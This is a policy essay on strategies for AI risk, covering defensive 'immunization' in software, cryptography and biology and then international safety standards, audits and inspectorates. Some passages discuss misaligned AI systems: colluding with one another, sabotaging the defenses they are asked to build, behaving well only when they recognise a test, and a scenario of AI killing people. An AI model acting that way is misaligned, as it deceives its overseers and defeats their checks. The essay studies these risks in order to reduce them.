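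Slow adoption of AI can hinder immunization as well as help it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organization to adopt it. Defenders usually do have to wait, because they are organizations such as hospitals and power companies. The more accurate the normal-technology view is about slow adoption in offices and factories, the longer new defenses will take to reach such organizations.

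Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that some of their recommendations depend on their view of AI. Early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI becomes. Releasing models openly would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue open release cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that did so could not take back the models already released.

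Critics can reject the premise that AI is merely a new tool and still accept much of the policy. *AI is not normal technology* rejects that premise, but treats this as a stronger reason not to slow defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks. Hardening hospitals is therefore much less controversial than open release.

### Does it cover misaligned AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defenses work against both misalignment and misuse, because a well-secured server should resist a runaway AI as well as it resists a human hacker. They also argue that a system prone to misreading its instructions would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was small and the company changed its practices, which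 is how ordinary technologies become safer. Toner is less confident, pointing out that people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Buterin defends immunization against superintelligence in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous power while everyone else's defenses stay much the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters. The defenses need not be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

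He sets three conditions. The leading AI must not control all local security forces, it must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not persuade people that defense is unnecessary. To resist persuasion, people would have their own AI advisers, "explicitly loyal" to them. He would settle for protecting politicians, officials and other key decision-makers first.

But an AI adviser can be loyal only if somebody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the scenario nobody does so in time. Another participant in the discussion points out that the defensive technologies would also come from AI. If the best systems were all misaligned and allied with each other, they could fail to invent the defenses that mattered, or supply poor versions.

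Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and being suspicious if the AI misses a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that this test would be conclusive, because experts disagree about which projects matter. An AI could work hard on dozens of impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Davidson's test seems most useful for simple defenses that people can evaluate themselves, such as filters and backups.

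### Many systems checking one another

A related hope is that many AI systems would restrain one another, but shared flaws could undermine this. Suppose five companies' systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. But the companies train their models with similar methods on similar data, so one flaw could affect every system. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the chance that all the systems are misaligned is at least 5%, however many companies there are. Lukas Finnveden, also writing in Kokotajlo's discussion, expects that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would cooperate against people and share the gains.

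The checking systems also need to be nearly as capable as the leading AI. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AI six months behind would lose, and would be more comfortable if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Davidson thinks six months is fine, because even a hostile AI would need years to build physical infrastructure. If Kokotajlo is right, today's downloadable models are too far behind to restrain the leading AI during an intelligence explosion, so rival laboratories would have to do it.

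An unreliable defender can be worse than none if it controls what it protects. An AI with authority to disconnect networks or direct the police would be dangerous if it were misaligned, and attackers would have a strong reason to take it over. This is one reason Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees where armor is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because people can't wear body armor all the time. Where there is a choice, the safest defenses are those that AI helps design but does not run. For example, an air filter that people have tested keeps working whatever happens to the model that designed it.

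### Who pays?

An air filter in a school also protects the students' families and everyone they meet, none of whom pay for it. Economists call such benefits public goods, and private buyers spend too little on them. Governments could pay for the rest, but Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government finds it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to fund and coordinate thousands of schools, utilities and agencies.

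Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. That would give a power company or a biology laboratory a strong reason to invest in security. It would do less for a poor rural hospital, which can't afford the security work or the damages, so governments would still have to pay to protect the weakest targets. Startups can build some of the other defenses. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for companies working on defensive acceleration. But startups need customers, and hardly anyone will buy disease monitoring for a whole city.

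Free software that everyone depends on has the same problem. To address it, Buterin proposes "deep funding", in which human jurors compare the contributions of a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to the rest. This is meant to fund essential projects that are too obscure to win money through popularity.

AI companies are best placed to contribute first because they can give defenders access to their newest models during the buffer. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider important but insufficient. The project also lets Anthropic decide whose systems become safe first, which gives the company some of the power that immunization is supposed to spread.

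## Whether defense can keep pace with attack

Immunization works only if better AI helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the more general question of who gains when both sides of a conflict invest more. They found that in some kinds of conflict, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later.

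### When more investment favors defense

Their model of hacking starts with software that contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to hold this many usable flaws, which security researchers call zero days:

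zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are 100 flaws and the two sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has about 9 zero days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 the number falls to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more zero days. Later, the defender already knows about almost everything the attacker finds. An attacker with half the defender's capacity gets half as many zero days, but the number still peaks when the defender has found half the flaws.

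Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A wall along half a border gives little protection because an army can go around it, while a complete wall may give far more than twice as much. They say four conditions together produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and a defender who spends enough must be able to protect every point. At lower spending, some points must stay exposed, and a single breach must be enough for the attack to achieve something.

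Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would interfere with one another long before they were packed densely enough to block every missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. In that case, more investment by both sides always means more damage.

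Better AI lets attackers and defenders each search far more code for the same money, so it resembles a large increase in both sides' investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automated searching was ambiguous. It could help attackers at first, but defenders might use similar tools to find the same flaws. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

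The writer Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, he argues that attack and defense in computing and biology have both improved greatly over the past century, while the balance between them has changed little. Part of the debate is about a graph of war deaths that shows no clear long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That seems right, because deaths can stay low when attacking is easy but few people want to attack.

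### Software: the bottleneck is fixing flaws

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new ones with AI's help, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

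Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant. Because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, to about 1,400 instead of 670. Google's shorter list suggests a smaller increase, of about two-thirds more exploited flaws per month. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the list contained 141 for the first eight months of 2026 and 127 for all of 2025.

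These figures aren't enough to determine whether defenders are keeping up. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, partly because more organizations can now give flaws official numbers, which inflates the published total. Epoch AI notes that public counts omit flaws that have been found but not disclosed, which could include those attackers are saving for later. The counts also don't distinguish a break-in at one small business from an attack that shuts down a hospital network.

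When attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws, it helps defenders who can tell which flaws matter. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to consider, for each flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system from the internet and whether they already use the flaw elsewhere. Agencies have three days to fix the worst cases.

But attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In November the company set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly numbered flaws within 24 hours, far too soon for a clinic that waited for its monthly update.

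Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that are already public, rather than to a large increase in zero days. Defenders may therefore be doing reasonably well in the search for flaws that Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled, but falling behind in fixing software and installing the fixes.

Large companies can repair their own products quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software with far fewer people.

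Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in such software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but marked only 15 more as fixed.

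The 4% figure is too low. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), only 217 of those 629 carry the ledger's "fixed" label. In May the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, according to Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The patched share has doubled since May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

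Some of that backlog is recent, and some of the flaws in it are not real. Maintainers received more than 3,000 reports that had not been independently checked, and the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products through Project Glasswing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that participants across the whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. VulnCheck, the project's harshest critic, sells vulnerability data.

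Slow repairs matter a great deal in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only some of the flaws it finds. With 100 flaws and equal searching, the attacker would have this many usable flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes 12% |
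|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, more searching never starts to favor them. The 12% figure reflects a single point in time, and maintainers will eventually fix more of the current backlog. Even so, AI that writes and tests repairs would now do more for immunization than AI that finds more flaws.

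### Cryptography: a test of early warning

A weakness in a common encryption standard can expose everyone who uses it, and replacing the standard takes years, so early warning is especially valuable. In July 2026 an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic described the work in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so the warning came before any harm was done.

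The discoveries announced in late November affect systems that are harder to replace. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind quantum-resistant encryption. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the new American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to keep moving to those standards.

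*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they found, and restricted access to their findings.

The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule for judging whether a switch to new encryption will come soon enough. Suppose messages must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers can store some messages sent before the switch is complete and read them while they still need to be secret. With *x* = 5, *y* = 8 and *z* = 15, every message stays secret long enough. If a discovery cuts *z* to 10, messages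 from the last three years of the switch are at risk, unless organizations finish switching in five years instead of eight.

Early warning can also be dangerous, because someone might steal the findings. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced new safeguards against misuse of their models but no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

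A pause in research makes more sense if others are unlikely to find the same weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the computer scientist Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the software flaws that defenders find. If that were also true of cryptography, research would produce dangerous secrets and little protection. If rediscovery is common, a pause mostly delays warning defenders about weaknesses that attackers are likely to find anyway.

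Some evidence suggests that AI searches repeat one another. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, although VulnCheck treated duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Repetition within one company is only weak evidence about its rivals. Still, other developers are seldom more than months behind, so a long pause at two American companies would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Keeping the details secret while organizations replace the vulnerable systems seems better than a pause.

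### Biology: some defenses don't depend on the pathogen

MIRI's researchers have little hope for a strategy of defense alone. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They add that threats of retaliation do not deter suicidal terrorists, so defenders would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

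They expect this but do not measure the balance between attack and defense. Making such weapons has been difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 infected nobody. That failure is less reassuring if AI can supply the skill the cult lacked.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions help separate two kinds of defense. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and nobody can prepare vaccines for every pathogen someone might make. Clean air and respirators don't have to be matched to a pathogen, and there are only so many buildings and people to protect, so complete coverage is at least possible. Defenders can also stop an epidemic without complete coverage. If each patient would infect three others, preventing just over two-thirds of infections makes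 the outbreak shrink.

DNA order screening, which could stop some attacks before they begin, has a mixed record. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that DNA suppliers' screening software did not reliably recognize harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team helped close this gap before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But much screening is voluntary, and suppliers outside the main industry consortium make up roughly a fifth of the market. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some risks at a small cost.

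If prevention fails, early detection gives people more time to respond. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, reads genetic material in wastewater to find outbreaks that doctors might miss. If infections double every four days, a system that raises the alarm when 1 person in 10,000 has caught the disease gives about 27 days more warning than one that needs 1 in 100.

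A month is not long enough to make a vaccine. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but public vaccination in Britain and the United States began 11 months later. Design already takes only days, so to deliver vaccines much sooner, AI would have to speed up testing and manufacturing, which depend on volunteers, factories and regulators.

Respirators could protect people during those months. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. If the chance of infection fell as much, stopping an outbreak in which each patient infects three others would require people to wear one in about three-quarters of the encounters that would otherwise spread the disease. That is unrealistic because family members infect each other at home. Protecting the workers who supply food,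 water and power is more feasible. At $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion, and governments could buy them years in advance.

### Which side is ahead in each field?

In software, defense can probably keep pace where one company finds a flaw, writes the repair and installs it automatically. It appears to be falling behind in volunteer projects and in organizations that install updates slowly, including many hospitals. More money for maintenance and automatic updates could change that without further advances in AI.

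Defenders are probably ahead in cryptography, because friendly researchers found the recent weaknesses and because replacements already exist for much of today's vulnerable encryption. Defenders could lose this lead if the researchers' secret findings leak or if organizations take too long to switch.

In biology, attackers have the advantage for now, mainly because governments have not installed or stockpiled enough of the defenses that work against many pathogens. Barnett and Scher are right to be pessimistic about inventing a cure for each new threat in time, but their argument is weaker for a society that has clean indoor air, universal DNA screening and enough respirators. Until those defenses are in place, an immunization strategy needs strict limits on access to the AI capabilities most useful for making biological weapons.

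## Standardization: common safety rules for rival developers

Limits on access to dangerous capabilities do little good if only some developers apply them. If four companies refuse to help users design a virus but a fifth is willing to help, attackers will use the fifth company's model. Standardization would apply the same minimum precautions to every developer, while leaving each with its own laboratories, models and profits.

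### How it differs from a halt and a joint project

Developers can remain rivals while sharing test methods, incident reports and even inspectors. Once they jointly own the models and jointly decide when to release them, they have moved from standardization to co-production.

The boundary with relinquishment is less clear, because a strict enough standard stops everyone. For example, a rule might forbid training a more capable model until its developer can show that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million per year. Nobody could show that today, so the rule would be a moratorium in practice. It makes sense to call a rule standardization only if some developers could realistically comply within a year or two. If only one could, the result would look more like dominance, since that company would have a legal monopoly.

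Such a rule would still differ from MIRI's draft treaty because any developer with enough evidence could resume work without waiting for governments to agree that the danger had passed. Optimists who expect to pass and pessimists who expect everyone to fail could therefore support the same rule, which makes it easier to adopt. Whoever judges the evidence would then have to settle their disagreement.

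### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Many proposals start from the nuclear precedent. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

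The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors audit the records, measure the material and install seals and cameras. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency considers about enough for a bomb. If the country cannot explain the gap, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

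This system failed in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, and had done some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One method used giant magnets, and few outsiders were looking for it because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but only in countries that accept it.

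An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way. It might audit the data centers that companies declare while someone trains a model elsewhere, or watch for enormous training runs and miss a method that needs less computing power.

Nuclear accounting also works poorly for AI models. Stolen plutonium shows up as missing inventory, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count chips, but even a correct count would reveal little about whether the models running on them are safe. Even the IAEA's binding checks cover only diversion to weapons, and its reactor safety standards are mostly advisory.

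The largest difference is who gets inspected. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes accept inspections only voluntarily, and only at sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the leaders, because they are building the most dangerous systems. The IAEA is therefore a good model for how to run inspections day to day, but a poor precedent for getting the United States and China to accept them.

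### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a design that needs no international inspectors inside laboratories. It has three parts:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards for how a country should oversee its AI developers.
2. The organization audits each country's laws and regulators, and certifies those that meet the standards.
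3. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them AI chips and other specialized inputs.

The organization could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each country that joined would then make it more expensive for the rest to stay out.

Trager and colleagues borrow from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts to prevent money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "gray list" of countries with serious gaps. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimate that being listed cuts foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. A body with no police or army can therefore put pressure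 on governments, at least those that need foreign investment.

The threat of losing trade is less likely to restrain a leading AI power the more it expects to gain by winning. In the two-player example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a country whose rival holds back gets 8.5 by racing and 6 by holding back too. To deter it from racing, the loss of trade would have to lower its payoff by more than 2.5, a quarter of the value of winning. If winning were worth 20 instead of 10, racing alone would bring 18, and the loss would have to exceed 12. Trade restrictions are therefore a reasonable incentive when the prize is commercial, but a much weaker one when a government expects victory to bring lasting military superiority.

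The import ban has also become harder to use since 2023. So much software, design and customer service now involves AI that few exports from an advanced economy are made without it. A ban on goods made with AI would be close to a general embargo, which few countries would impose on the United States or China. Restrictions on inputs to AI are more credible because they are narrower, and they give the Netherlands, where ASML is based, more influence than its size suggests.

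Certification protects secrets well, since only national regulators enter the laboratories. But everyone must trust those regulators, and a government might be lenient with a company it considers vital to national power. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could meet every standard and still race to develop military AI.

### National rules that others copy

Common rules can also spread without a treaty. When a large jurisdiction regulates its own developers and everyone else who sells there, companies find it simpler to follow the same rules everywhere, and other governments copy what seems to work. The European Union's AI Act is the main example.

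The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need a license in advance, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

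Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That is doubtful because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, while the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's own test. In an intelligence explosion, the most important models may be the ones that laboratories keep for their own research. The Act also exempts military AI.

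American states have copied one another's AI safety rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York then revised its bill to resemble California's. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators behind three state laws called this summer's incidents a warning shot. But copying works best among governments that already want similar rules. China has little reason to adopt a law because California has one, and even if it did, nobody outside China would check that it was followed.

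In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls for much tougher national rules. He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. He would also halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement, so his plan combines standardization with a narrow form of relinquishment.

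### The declarations of 2026

Support for common standards grew quickly after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. It remained open to others. Aguirre wrote that 22 countries had adopted it, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number as 21.

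The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, and to give them enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, though they are the countries that most need to agree.

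The day after President Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN General Assembly, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Some leading American companies are therefore asking for more international coordination than their government will accept. The government can also overrule them. Reuters reported in October that the administration had only just stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

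In an open letter that month, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the narrower proposal that an international body set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. A government could accept his diagnosis and still adopt the letter's proposal, because containment standards should prevent engineering failures.

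Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed in Paris on November 9, goes further on paper. Its signatories are nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use, which covers the gap in the EU's law. The signatories will also work toward a common framework for evaluations and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.

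But the declaration does not specify how much risk is too much. It defers to standards that national authorities set or recognize, and developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

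Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks. His term ends this month, so his successor would have to see the effort through. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a 2025 statement in which more than 200 people, ten of them Nobel laureates, asked for international limits by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration contains such limits.

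### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen voluntary national standards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, so the accord covers ordinary frontier models and does not ban anything.

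Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an accord with four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn these into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

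On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the auditors are due before the standards they might check against.

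The accord is still a useful start. It includes Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Declaration, and it could create a profession of AI auditors that a later law or treaty would need. But it has no common limits, penalties or foreign participants, so it falls short as a strategy for an intelligence explosion.

### What standardization assumes

A safety standard works only if someone can measure the risk, as engineers can when they calculate how much load a steel bridge can bear. AI evaluators mostly count failures in tests, and ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a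 failure. A model that just met this standard could still misbehave 100 times a day if it performed a million tasks a day.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models can sometimes recognize a test, and a misaligned one would have a reason to behave well during it. So it is too early to write a standard that certifies a highly capable model as safe. Regulators can already write standards for precautions they can check directly, such as isolated test networks, a working shutdown system and prompt reporting of incidents. Those rules would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, but they would be less reassuring for a system that could defeat the precautions.

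**Nobody is too far ahead.** A leader that expects to win has little to gain from common rules, as Parikh's conditions suggest. The gap between American and Chinese developers is several months, which is probably small enough for both to fear losing. It may grow if one side's AI research accelerates more than the other's, which is a reason to negotiate early.

Common safety rules depend on institutions being ready in time, and the record is mostly discouraging. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957, but its system for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material dates from the early 1970s. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. An intelligence explosion that lasted two years would be over before institutions this slow were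 ready.

Governments can move faster after a shock. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and in September 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Both cases had advantages that AI lacks. Only a few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes were in development. In 2001 no permanent member of the Council wanted to veto the order. Guterres's one-year target is possible for a short list of precautions, but very optimistic for a working inspectorate.

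A sudden jump in capability could make common safety rules obsolete before developers can update them. Suppose capability doubles ten times in just under 24 months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If a standards body meets every six months, capability doubles once between its meetings in months 12 and 18, then eight times between months 18 and 24, a 256-fold increase. Rules that suited the models in month 18 could be useless well before the next meeting.

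### Standards that lag

Rules can become outdated even at today's pace. EU negotiators settled on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If better algorithms have cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year since then, a training run of about 4 × 10²³ operations can now produce an equally capable model that escapes the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model individually, but somebody has to notice the model first. The drafters have also struggled to keep up. The Commission's original proposal predated ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

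The best way to keep safety rules from falling behind AI progress is to write rules that do not need frequent revision. A regulator could require developers to present evidence that each new model is safe, and forbid them to use it until an evaluator accepts the evidence. Faster progress would then lengthen the queue for approval instead of widening the gap in the rules. Amodei's waiting period is similar, because each significantly more capable model triggers it automatically. Such rules put more pressure on the evaluators, who would have to keep refusing approval while companies and perhaps generals insisted that a rival was about to win. They also move standardization closer to a moratorium, since development would stop whenever developers could not produce enough evidence of safety.

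### Capture by the largest companies

Safety rules can protect established companies from competition. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Regulators can exempt developers far from the frontier, as the EU's threshold does. But a small company can build a dangerous model, especially by copying a larger model, so exemptions should depend on what a model can do rather than how much its developer earns.

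In a more serious form of capture, companies may shape the standards and choose who checks them. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, and many of those who do have worked for one or hope to. American aviation regulators delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The Accord's companies will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that economists have tested in another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them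 from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, and there are far fewer qualified AI auditors to assign at random. But paying auditors from a common fund, having someone other than the audited company choose them, and repeating some of their tests would require no new science. The six companies could agree to all three before the auditors start work.

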